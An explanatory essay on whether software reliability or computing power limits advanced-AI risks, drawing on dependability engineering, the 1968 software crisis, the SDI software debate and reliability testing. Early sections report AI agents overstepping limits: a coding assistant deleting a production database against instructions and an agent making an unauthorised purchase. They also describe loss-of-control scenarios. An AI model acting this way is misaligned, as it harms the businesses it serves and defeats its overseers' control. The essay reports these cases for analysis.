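# Whether software reliability or computing power limits the risks from advanced AI

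## The question and the terms it needs

People who forecast the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the growth of computing power determines how large those dangers become and how soon they arrive. Some estimate the dangers from that growth, while others think faulty software limits them, because a fast machine can do no more than its programs do correctly.

Both sides can cite facts in their favour. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted that AI developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that computing power would continue to matter. They also called the abilities of leading systems "jagged", because models that could answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture.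 How much either fact matters depends on what it means to limit the risk.

### What a limit on the risk could mean

A limit on the risks could mean a limit on arrival, meaning whether and when anyone builds dangerous AI. If only a shortage of computing power is holding it back, a forecaster can predict the date by extending the trend in chips. If nobody yet knows how to write or train the software, the date will be delayed by however long that takes to learn, and cheaper chips may not bring it much closer.

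Even if the machine exists, it might be unable to carry out a long harmful plan without making a mistake that stops it or gives it away. Bengio and colleagues call the extreme case loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this would likely require a system to work alone for extended periods and combine several abilities in sequence, in the real world, while people tried to stop it. A limit of this kind on what the system can do depends on how errors accumulate over a long task and how many of them the system can repair.

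An AI can also do damage without a harmful plan, because a failure can be harmful in itself. In 2025 a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this case alongside an unauthorised purchase by an OpenAI agent and illegal business advice from a New York City chatbot.

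Unreliable software can therefore reduce one risk from AI while increasing another. Errors frequent enough to make a hostile system's plan fail partway through would also injure patients if they occurred in a hospital's software.

It also helps to separate how often an AI system fails from how severe its failures are. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, approximate the risk from an AI system as the probability that it violates a constraint multiplied by the expected severity of a violation. If an agent (an AI system that acts on its own, for instance by editing files or placing orders) breaks a rule on one task in 100, at a cost of $10 each time, its expected damage is 10 cents a task. If another agent breaks a rule on only one task in 100,000, but at a cost of $10 million each time, its expected damage is $100 a task, which is a thousand times higher even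 though it fails a thousand times less often.

### Terms for computing power

Hardware capability is how much computation machines can do, in total or for a given price. If a data centre replaces its chips with ones that are twice as fast for the same price, its hardware capability doubles, even if its software stays the same.

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers often count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A training run that keeps 1,000 chips busy for 60 days uses twice the compute of a run that keeps the same chips equally busy for 30 days.

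Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip doubles about every two years, which makes a 32-fold increase in a decade. Many writers use the name loosely for the falling price of computation. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier did so in his 2000 Edge essay *One Half a Manifesto*, which argued that software had not kept up with hardware. He wrote that speed for a given cost doubled every year and a half, which compounds to about a hundredfold increase in ten years.

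### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides engineers' standard vocabulary for what goes wrong in computers. The paper grew out of committee work begun in 1980. It defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error.

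A programmer writing a payroll program might forget about leap years. The missing rule is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. On 29 February the program calculates the wrong number of days, which is an error. If the wrong number reaches somebody's payslip, the program has failed. If another routine overwrites the number first, no failure occurs and probably nobody notices. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, trace the same path from a programmer's mistake, through a dormant fault, to a failed service.

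Whether a system has failed depends on what it is for, so a program can follow its written specification exactly and still fail because the specification was wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as failure, which is hard for AI. Pan and colleagues name the lack of an agreed definition of failure among the main obstacles to measuring AI reliability. They would count a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure, but would count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the question to a person. A tester who marked only final answers could report a quite different failure rate for the same system.

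Defect is an everyday word for a fault, and defect density is the number of faults per thousand lines of code. A 200,000-line program with 100 known faults has a density of 0.5. The measure is a poor guide to how often a program fails, because a fault in a routine that nobody uses may never have any effect, while a fault in the login screen bothers every user every day. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive, meaning that only a rare combination of internal state and outside requests triggers them and engineers struggle to reproduce them. Defect density also fits learned systems badly, because their behavior depends mostly on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can count mistakes in those line by line.

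### Reliability, capability and brittleness

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should over repeated use and changing conditions. A lift that stops at the right floor on 9,999 rides out of 10,000 is reliable. Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability needs a stated period and operating conditions, and that the evidence for it is no longer valid once somebody changes the model, the data or the tools around it.

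Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. An AI that proves a hard theorem once in 50 attempts has the capability to prove it. A system can be much more capable than it is reliable. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task, then in five independent attempts it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. The first figure matters to a tester interested in capability, and the second matters to a customer who needs the job done every day. A less capable system can also be highly reliable within its range, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. A pocket calculator is an obvious example.

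Brittleness is the tendency to fail abruptly when conditions change slightly. Lanier wrote in Cato Unbound's *The Gory Antigora* (2006) that software "breaks before it bends". Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that fails because a database has returned its columns in a different order. The information is all there, and a human clerk would hardly notice the change.

### Failure rates and hazard rates

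A failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use. A car that needs rescuing four times in 100,000 miles has a failure rate of one per 25,000 miles. Without the mileage, the number of rescues can't be used to compare the car's reliability with another's. For AI, the unit may be a mile, an hour of work on a task, or a single call to a software tool. Pan and colleagues complain that reports of AI incidents rarely record any such measure of use.

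A hazard rate is the chance that something fails in the next period of time, given that it hasn't failed so far. If 100 of 1,000 pumps fail in the first year and 90 of the remaining 900 fail in the second, the hazard is 10% in both years. Electropedia, an online engineering vocabulary, defines the hazard rate more strictly as the limit of this chance per unit of time as the period shrinks towards zero. This gives h(t) = f(t)/R(t), where f(t) is the density of failures at time t and R(t), the reliability function, is the probability of surviving beyond t. If the hazard stays constant at h, then R(t) = e^(−ht), so the probability of survival decays exponentially.

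Hazards often change over time. IEEE's *Failure Rate* describes the "bathtub curve" of manufactured goods, in which the hazard starts high because badly made units fail early, stays roughly flat for a long middle period, and rises as parts wear out.

NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, notes that people often use "failure rate" and "hazard rate" interchangeably, and it uses both only for the first failure of items that are not repaired. An AI attempting a task fits that description fairly well if its first uncorrected mistake ends the attempt. The hazard rate therefore matters for the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated probability.

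### Nines and the 100-step task

Engineers often state reliability by counting nines. A success rate of 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. Engineers also count nines for availability, the share of time a service is up.

| Rate | Failures | Outage per year, if the rate is availability | 100 independent steps all succeed | 1,000 independent steps all succeed |
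|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 3.7 days | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 5.3 minutes | 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring more nines can be expensive. The specification for AAS, a planned replacement for the ageing US air traffic control systems, at first allowed a complete outage of only 3 seconds a year, which is about seven nines. A new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to 5 minutes, about five nines. Avižienis and colleagues cite AAS to show how an unjustifiably strict requirement can raise costs and even sink a project. They put the money wasted there at $1.5 billion. Engineers may still ask for more nines where lives are at stake. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, or nine nines for each hour.

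The last two columns of the table rest on a rule in the NIST handbook that the reliability of a system of independent components, all of which must work, is the product of the components' reliabilities. The same rule applies to the steps of a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, two steps both succeed 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of the time, and 100 steps all succeed 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure for 100 steps is about 90%. A small improvement on each step, from 99% to 99.9%, therefore turns a 100-step task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Adding one more nine to the per-step reliability also lets a system attempt a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success.

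The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that no mistake is corrected, and either assumption may be wrong. If mistakes cluster so that every step fails on one attempt in 100 and none fails on the other 99, each step succeeds 99% of the time and so does the whole task. If every attempt instead contains a mistake at exactly one of its 100 steps, chosen at random, each step still succeeds 99% of the time but the task always fails. A 99% success rate per step is therefore compatible with a task success rate anywhere from 0 to 99%. Pan and colleagues accordingly warn against multiplying the reliabilities of AI components without evidence of independence.

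Repairing mistakes also changes the result. Suppose a checker catches nine mistakes in ten and has the agent redo the step. Uncaught mistakes fall from 1% to about 0.1% of steps, and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%, although the agent is no better.

### Why faster is not the same as more accurate

Moore's law, in its loose sense, concerns how many steps a machine can take per second or per dollar. The share of steps that go wrong depends instead on the program and its inputs. The same program on a chip twice as fast makes the same mistakes in half the time, so failures per hour go up if the owner uses the extra speed to do more work. For example, a program that errs once in 10,000 steps and takes 100 steps an hour fails about once every 100 hours. If it runs a hundred times faster, it fails about once an hour, even though its error rate per step is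 unchanged.

Extra computation can still improve accuracy if people use it to catch errors, an idea older than electronic machines. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended giving the same computation to separate and independent "computers", and thought the check would be more decisive if they used different methods. Avižienis and colleagues quote Lardner in their history of the field. The gain can be large. If three independent calculators each err 1% of the time and the majority decides, at least two err together only about 0.03% of the time.

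Running extra copies helps when the copies fail independently. Hardware parts tend to break separately, so when one copy of a circuit fails, an identical one can take over. But three copies of one program contain the same faults, so an input that reliably triggers one of those faults makes all three return the same wrong answer. More chips alone do not supply the versions, designed and built separately by people, that Avižienis and colleagues conclude are needed to protect against reproducible design faults. For elusive faults, they conclude that going back to a saved state and trying again can get a system past the problem.

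Developers of learned systems can also use computation to train a larger model, or to let a model produce more intermediate steps before it answers, which they call inference-time scaling. Bengio and colleagues credit inference-time scaling with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Researchers have to measure how many errors a given amount of compute removes, and on which tasks. A doubling of speed every two years neither implies nor rules out a halving of errors over the same period.

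## Why engineers doubted large software, 1968 to 1987

Engineers doubted whether software could keep up with hardware long before today's AI. In October 1968, NATO's science committee held a conference in Garmisch, Germany, on why large programs so often arrived late and full of mistakes. More than fifty people from eleven countries attended. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the edited record of the meeting, explains that the organisers chose the phrase "software engineering" to provoke, because it implied that programmers still lacked the theory and discipline of established engineers.

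### The software crisis of 1968

Participants repeatedly discussed OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new line of computers. Edward David of Bell Laboratories said that, by IBM's own figures, the system cost more than $50 million a year during its preparation and took at least 5,000 person-years of work. He said programmers' estimates of effort were often within 10 to 30% when they repeated a familiar kind of job, but were likely to be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4 when the job involved new ideas.

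Some customers also wanted very high reliability. Harr, a speaker who worked on electronic telephone exchanges, had to keep downtime to no more than two hours in 40 years, an availability of more than 99.999%. Harr's team correctly assumed in its planning that the software would still contain errors when it went into service.

Those present disagreed about how bad things were. Some spoke of a "software crisis", but Kenneth Kolence disliked the word "crisis". He said that payroll and sorting programs worked well and that the trouble was with large systems. John Buxton thought it obvious that 99% of computers worked tolerably. Douglas Ross replied that healthy arms and legs don't help someone who is having a heart attack.

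The historian Hellige (2006) considers the description of the software crisis "greatly exaggerated" and notes that the organisers combined it with recipes for solving the crisis. Most of the evidence at Garmisch was testimony from people who had been through difficult projects. It supports the narrower claim that the difficulty grew with size and novelty, and later experience fits that claim fairly well. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering* (2018), Randell judged that packaged software, an industry that did not exist in 1968, had been very successful, while some large one-off systems still suffered from much the same problems.

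### Why better machines made programming harder

Programmers in the 1950s struggled to fit their work into slow machines with tiny memories, and many expected programming to become easy once the machines improved. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that programming had instead grown from a mild problem into a gigantic one, because computers had become more than a thousand times as powerful and people's ambitions for them had grown in proportion.

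Dijkstra thought the reliability of hardware had improved perhaps even more dramatically than its power, and that this was partly why people now attempted programs they would not have dared to write before. On this account, software seems unreliable partly because people use each improvement to try something harder, so programmers could be getting better while the failure rate of the most ambitious systems stayed the same.

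Dijkstra was nevertheless an optimist. Because testing can't show that a program is free of bugs, he wanted programmers to prove each program correct as they wrote it, and to write only programs simple enough for a person to reason about. He thought that well before the end of the 1970s, this approach could produce the kinds of systems then being built with a few per cent of the labour and virtually no bugs. That did not happen. By the mid-1980s academics had widely accepted many of these ideas, but David Parnas, a software engineer who had tried to apply them for the US Navy, said they had changed little of what working programmers did.

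### Brooks and the missing silver bullet

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, offered a general explanation for such disappointments in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the tools people use, and essential ones, which come from the problem itself. In a program that calculates pensions, keeping track of which memory cell holds the retirement age is an accidental difficulty. Working out what the rules require when somebody has changed jobs, divorced and moved abroad is an essential difficulty, and a better programming language will not remove it.

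Brooks named four essential properties of software: it is complex, it has to conform to other systems and human institutions, people constantly want it changed, and nobody can see it or draw it the way an architect draws a building. Major past improvements, such as high-level languages, had removed accidental difficulties. He therefore predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

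If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of the work, removing them all makes programmers 1/(1 − *a*) times as productive. If they take up 40% of a 100-month project, removing them still leaves 60 months of work, a productivity gain of about 1.7 times. A tenfold gain would require *a* to be at least 90%, and Brooks thought that earlier improvements had already brought it below that.

Brooks left open the possibility that several smaller gains could multiply into a tenfold improvement in software. He recommended building prototypes, growing systems a little at a time, and buying software instead of writing it. He also thought it was unfair to compare software with hardware, because no other technology in history had improved as fast as computer hardware. The arithmetic also depends on people continuing to do the essential part of the work at about the same speed.

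### Parnas and the missile defence

In the 1980s these general doubts became a dispute about one missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars. It grew out of President Reagan's request in March 1983 that American scientists make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The plan envisaged sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground, coordinated by computers. The software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check which shots had hit. It would have little time, because a missile's engines burn for several minutes, its warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes more, and the last chance to intercept them may last as little as 40 seconds.

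In 1985 the SDI organisation invited Parnas to join an advisory panel on computing, at $1,000 a day. He resigned in June and sent eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) stressed that he did not object to weapons work; he had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

His argument starts from the reasons people can trust other machines. In much traditional engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers who have tested an amplifier at two nearby voltages can be fairly confident about the voltages in between. Digital hardware lacks this continuity and can be in a vast number of states, but its designers build it from many copies of a few small circuits. They can test each kind of circuit exhaustively and then rely on the copies to work the same way.

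Software has neither advantage. It can be in even more states than the non-repetitive parts of the hardware, and programmers have little reason to write the same piece twice, because they can reuse it. A single 64-bit input allows about 18 billion billion cases, and a tester who tried a billion of them a second would need almost 600 years. The tester also cannot safely skip the cases in between. If a program treats any object lighter than 50 kilograms as a decoy, a change of one gram in the estimated weight could decide whether the defence fires at a warhead or ignores it. Parnas regarded this difference from hardware as fundamental and thought better technology would not remove it.

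Ordinary programs have the same weakness, and people still use them. Parnas thought this was possible because programming is a trial-and-error craft in which programmers correct the mistakes that users find. He recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to make corrections, and debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. This approach would not work for a missile defence, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war or have time to repair it during one.

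The designers would also have to guess what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could predict which sensors, computers and communication links would survive. Parnas knew of programs that kept working when some of their equipment failed, but only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, spare computing capacity was available, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. An SDI system would meet none of these conditions.

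Parnas then went through the proposed remedies. Better software engineering methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them, and they were hard to apply. A Navy project that used them, which he had helped start in 1977, was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. Mathematicians had proved programs correct, but the ones he had seen were well under 500 lines long. A proof also needs a specification to check the program against, and nobody could write one for SDI that they trusted. He especially distrusted the AI of the time. Its developers copied experts' rules of thumb into programs and added a new rule whenever a case went wrong, so nobody could tell when a program would fail.

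Parnas concluded that even if the programmers somehow succeeded, nobody would ever be able to believe it with any confidence. No theorem ruled the system out, but his case did not depend on one, because a country deciding whether to rely on a defence needs evidence that it works. Some defenders of SDI attacked a stronger claim than his. A draft *Statement on SDI* from 1985 objected to the implication that principles of computer science showed the required programs to be impossible, and accused critics of wishful thinking.

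### The Eastport reply

The rest of the panel reported in December 1985. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) accepted much of what Parnas had said, including that software of this size would contain errors and that nobody could test the whole defence short of war. Its members expected hardware to keep improving rapidly and software slowly, and they warned against expecting any one technique to be a "magic bullet". They also thought the designs contractors had shown them were infeasible, because the companies had chosen the sensors and weapons and left the software to be added afterwards.

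The panel proposed changing the design to demand less of the software. One central program that tracked every object and directed every weapon would be fragile. The panel preferred many small battle groups of satellites, which would pick targets largely from their own data and pass only summaries up a chain of command. Some groups would then shoot at the same missile, but in the panel's preliminary simulations this duplication required only about 20% more shots than perfect coordination. In effect, the panel proposed using extra weapons and faster computers so that the programs could be simpler.

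The panel also expected loose coordination to solve the problem of testing. It pointed out that nobody had ever launched the whole American nuclear arsenal either. But if one type of missile hit its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners could assume that about 80% of those missiles would do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. If the battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test one and infer how the whole defence would perform.

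The inference requires the battle groups to fail independently, as well as a good test result. Suppose there are 100 groups, each with a 90% chance of working. If they fail independently, about 90 will work in any given attack, and the number will almost never fall below 70. If instead they all share a fault that one attack in ten triggers, the average is still 90, but none will work in those attacks. Testing one group at a time would give 90% in both cases.

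The Eastport Study Group recognized part of this difficulty. It suggested that different companies should build the groups with different software, and it called for larger experiments to test whether separate teams of programmers make the same mistakes. It also admitted that some coordination was too valuable to give up, such as preventing too many warheads from reaching the same area, and that engineers would have to rely on simulations to test that coordination.

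Parnas disputed the case for the software in a letter to the journal *Science*. In *Star Wars Software*, Cohen and Seitz, two of the panel's members, complained that he was answering his own concerns instead of their report. He did address loose coordination directly in an essay reprinted in *SDI* (Parnas 1988) under the subtitle "A Violation of Professional Responsibility". He argued that a battle group would need data from other satellites to track missiles accurately and pick out decoys, and that each group would have to do nearly everything the whole system did, so his original objections applied to it too. The groups would also affect one another without exchanging any messages. Debris from a target destroyed by one group might blind another's sensors, and one group's failure might overload its neighbours. He argued that only a real battle could show that such things would not happen.

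I think Parnas had the stronger argument about testing, because the panel's inference required an independence that only a battle could have confirmed. But the panel was right that reliability depends on the design of the whole system and not only on the number of bugs in it. It noted that errors in the Space Shuttle's software had delayed launches, but that none had ever shown up in the critical code for ascent and descent. The two sides also set different standards. Parnas took the president's words literally and asked for a defence that people could trust to make missiles obsolete. The panel hoped for one good enough to leave Soviet planners unsure whether an attack would succeed, and such a defence could tolerate many more failures.

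In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, found a significant probability that software problems would make the defence fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected that conclusion. By the time of the *1990 Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*, the plan had changed to include Brilliant Pebbles, small interceptors meant to operate largely on their own. This was a step towards what the panel had recommended. The government wound up the programme in 1993 without deploying either version, so the case can't show whether the software would have worked.

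Missile defence is also an unusual case, because the system had to work the first time, against an opponent trying to defeat it, whereas most software gets many chances. An AI attempting a harmful plan that people are trying to stop might be closer to missile defence, while an AI that answers customers' questions is closer to ordinary software.

### Why software reliability lagged behind hardware

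Faster chips do not remove any of the causes of unreliability that engineers described in this period. The most basic is that software fails because of design faults, not wear, and a spare copy has the same faults. At Garmisch, Alexander d'Agapeyeff said that duplicate equipment had reduced the danger from hardware faults and led users to expect more reliability, while software had no comparable backup. Hardware can also have design faults, but according to Parnas they are exceptional and usually occur in the parts of a computer that do not repeat.

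Discontinuity, which is close to what Lanier would later call brittleness, makes those faults hard to find. Interaction between parts makes faults even harder to find, because two components that each work correctly alone can fail together. Ten components have 45 possible pairs and 100 components have 4,950, not counting groups of three or the order in which things happen. Parnas mentioned a space shuttle launch that could not go ahead because of an unlucky sequence of events in its computers that extensive testing had missed. Interaction also makes repairs expensive. D'Agapeyeff estimated that in large systems in constant use, testing a change cost almost 100 times as much as making it.

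Requirements often change while programmers are still writing the software. Customers often do not know what they want until they have used a version of the system, and Parnas found that people could write a good specification in advance only if they had built a similar program before. Each later change can introduce new faults, so a program can get worse with age even though nothing in it wears out.

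Buyers contributed to the problem too, because they often rewarded features and promises more than reliability. Robert McClure told the Garmisch conference that users of an older IBM computer had been satisfied for years with a limited operating system that generally did what it was supposed to. When another manufacturer, SDS, delivered a new machine with a substantially better system, its customers complained loudly because the company had promised them far more. Buxton objected that salesmen presented research as routine production. Manufacturers also usually included software in the price of the computer, so customers could not show what it was worth by refusing to pay for it. After a debate, a large majority of those present favoured charging for software separately.

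Users may also have cared less about reliability than engineers supposed. A participant named Smith described going to a computer centre at its busiest time and secretly injecting errors into a shared system once or twice an hour, some of which crashed the whole system. Nobody complained, apparently because it came back quickly and people could keep working. A manufacturer had little reason to pay for greater reliability for customers like these. The telephone company did, and it designed its exchanges from the start to keep running despite their own errors.

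## How often software fails and what testing can show, 1984 to 2026

The engineers who argued at Garmisch and over missile defence relied mostly on their own experience, because few people had measured how often programs failed in use. To work out a failure rate, somebody has to record both the failures and the hours of use, and hardly anybody recorded the hours. IBM did, because it charged customers for machine time, as Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?*

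### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM used such records to study whether customers should install every fix the company sent them or wait until a fault caused them trouble. Installing fixes took work, and a fix could introduce a new fault. Adams treated each fault as having its own failure rate and estimated how widely those rates varied.

Software faults vary greatly in how often they cause errors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a finding that about a third of the faults studied each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running. Running 5,000 machines for one year adds up to the same total, so a company with many customers will hear about faults that any one customer will almost certainly never meet.

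At the other extreme, a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures, a finding that Fenton and Neil (1999) discuss in *Software metrics*. Suppose a program has 33 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, and one that causes a failure every two years. The 33 rare faults together cause about one failure every 150 years. Fixing all 33 would remove 97% of the faults but only about 1% of the failures.

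Adams concluded that most of the benefit came from fixing a few troublesome faults early in a program's life. Once the code had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer did better to wait for a problem than to install fixes in advance. The dataset is old, and Jones calls it tiny, but it is one of the few public ones that include usage data.

The same spread of rates explains why debugging gets slower. Testers find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini estimated from the test records of one command and control system that the average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold over that period, while reliability improved less than fourfold.

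### Why defects per line do not give failures per hour

Defect counts are much easier to find than failure rates. Steve McConnell's textbook *Code Complete* (2004) gives an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code. Coverity, a company whose tool scans code for likely mistakes, reported 0.59 defects per thousand lines in open-source programs and 0.72 in commercial ones for 2013. The tool counts only the kinds of mistake it can recognise, so these lower figures do not mean the programs were better than those behind McConnell's average.

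The Space Shuttle's flight software had far fewer errors per line than either. Charles Fishman reported in the magazine *Fast Company* in 1996 that each of its last three versions, about 420,000 lines long, had contained a single error, or about 0.002 per thousand lines. He estimated that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000. When the group that maintained the software found an error, they also fixed their attention on the weakness in their procedures that had let it through. The group had about 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, or roughly $83 per line every year, which few companies could afford to spend on an office program.

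None of these densities converts simply into failures per hour, because users see a failure only if some input triggers the mistake and the effect becomes visible, as Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* points out. A defect count also leaves out mistakes nobody has found.

Finding many faults before release may even be a good sign. Fenton and Neil describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system with hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in use. Testers had probably worked hardest on those modules, but the researchers had no record of testing effort to check this.

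Bishop and Bloomfield showed in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996) that the number of faults does set a ceiling on the failure rate. A fault that causes failures at a rate λ has a chance e^(−λt) of going unnoticed for t hours, so on average it contributes λe^(−λt) to the failure rate after that time. This contribution is small for faults that cause frequent failures, because somebody has probably found and fixed them by then, and for faults that rarely cause failures. It is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e about 2.718. A program that starts with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et) after t hours.

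For a program that starts with 100 faults and runs for 10,000 hours, the ceiling is one failure every 272 hours. The real rate could be much lower, depending on how failure rates are distributed across the faults. The theory assumes that people use the program in much the same way throughout, and that programmers correctly fix each fault the first time it causes a failure. Records from telephone exchanges and other systems broadly agreed with the theory over long periods. But the ceiling falls so slowly that even a program that starts with one fault would have to run for about 42,000 years before its ceiling reached one failure in a billion hours.

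Most newer datasets still do not record how many hours the software was used. Shape of Code, for example, analysed several projects by the number of faults fixed per line in each file, but a heavily used file may need more fixes because more people run into its mistakes. Jones notes that other recent datasets record downloads, installations or page views, which are only rough substitutes for use.

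Complex software has sometimes done surprisingly well when people have measured outages directly. Kuhn (1997) studied failures in the US public telephone network and found that software errors caused only 2% of outage minutes. Overloads caused 44%, acts of nature 18% and mistakes by telephone company staff 14%. The average software failure still affected 118,000 customers for about two hours. But telephone companies had designed their exchanges to recover from errors, as they had told the Garmisch conference. Gray (1985) described a similar approach in the Tandem NonStop computers, which ran for years between failures, more than a hundred times longer than conventional designs.

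### How long a test has to run

Engineers can test whether a finished program is reliable enough by running it and counting the failures. The best possible result is no failures, and it is fairly easy to work out what that would prove.

If a program fails at a constant rate r, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−rt). Engineers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below r need a test so long that a program failing at rate r would pass it only 5% of the time. More generally, for confidence C, they set e^(−rt) equal to 1 − C. Solving for t gives

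t = −ln(1 − C)/r.

For 95% confidence, the test has to last about three times the average interval between failures that the engineers want to rule out, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence | Time on one machine | Time on 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
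| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

If the program fails once during the test, the engineers must test for about 4.7 times the interval instead of three times. If they fix the fault, they can't just resume the test where they stopped, because the repair may have introduced another fault. The same arithmetic applies to the miles a driverless car has to cover in testing.

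The last row of the table corresponds to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this limit is not absurdly strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined whether engineers could avoid the problem. They considered a slightly stricter requirement, a chance of failure of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of more than a million years before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

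They then looked at models that predict reliability from how quickly testers have been finding faults. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

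Running tests faster than real time can, in principle, shorten them. According to Butler and Finelli, a program that receives only one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test it at ten inputs a second. A flight control program already receives at least ten inputs a second in normal operation, so faster testing would save much less time.

Cheaper computing has weakened this part of Butler and Finelli's argument since 1993. A data centre that ran 100,000 simulated copies at 100 times normal speed would accumulate 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. But the result would apply to real flights only if the simulated inputs occurred as often as they would in reality, including the very rare combinations. Running the simulator for longer will not produce a combination that its designers did not think of. Somebody also has to decide whether each output was correct,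 which they thought would often take longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the observer should then give the program a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another 1,000 hours is 50%, but the chance of lasting another million is only about 0.1%.

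Someone with good reasons to trust the program beforehand can be more confident, but it is hard to justify enough trust. Suppose a company has used the same method for eight earlier programs, and all eight were extremely reliable. A similar calculation, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives a 90% chance that the ninth will be too, which is far below the confidence people want in an aircraft.

They also considered mathematical proof, which does not require sampling inputs, but like Parnas they doubted the formal descriptions on which proofs depend. Machine-checked proofs have since become much more practical, but they still depend on formal descriptions that may be wrong.

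Engineers can measure software reliability in some cases, but extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate, especially for a new program. The testing in the first row of the table takes 30 hours on 1,000 machines, and Littlewood and Strigini thought accurate predictions were often possible at modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers could quantify reliability in at least one useful case, and warned that those who merely followed a standard might miss chances to reduce risk.

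### How aviation certifies software anyway

Regulators have approved software in airliners for decades without calculating the chance that it will fail. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement excluded software faults. Engineers calculate the chance that sensors, wires and processors will break, but they judge the software by how its developers produced it.

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, sets stricter objectives for programs whose failure would be more serious. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, have other people review the work, and test the code thoroughly. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, testers must show that the program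 blocks it when either condition is not met. This testing is expensive, and although it checks the logic programmers wrote, it reveals little about conditions they forgot.

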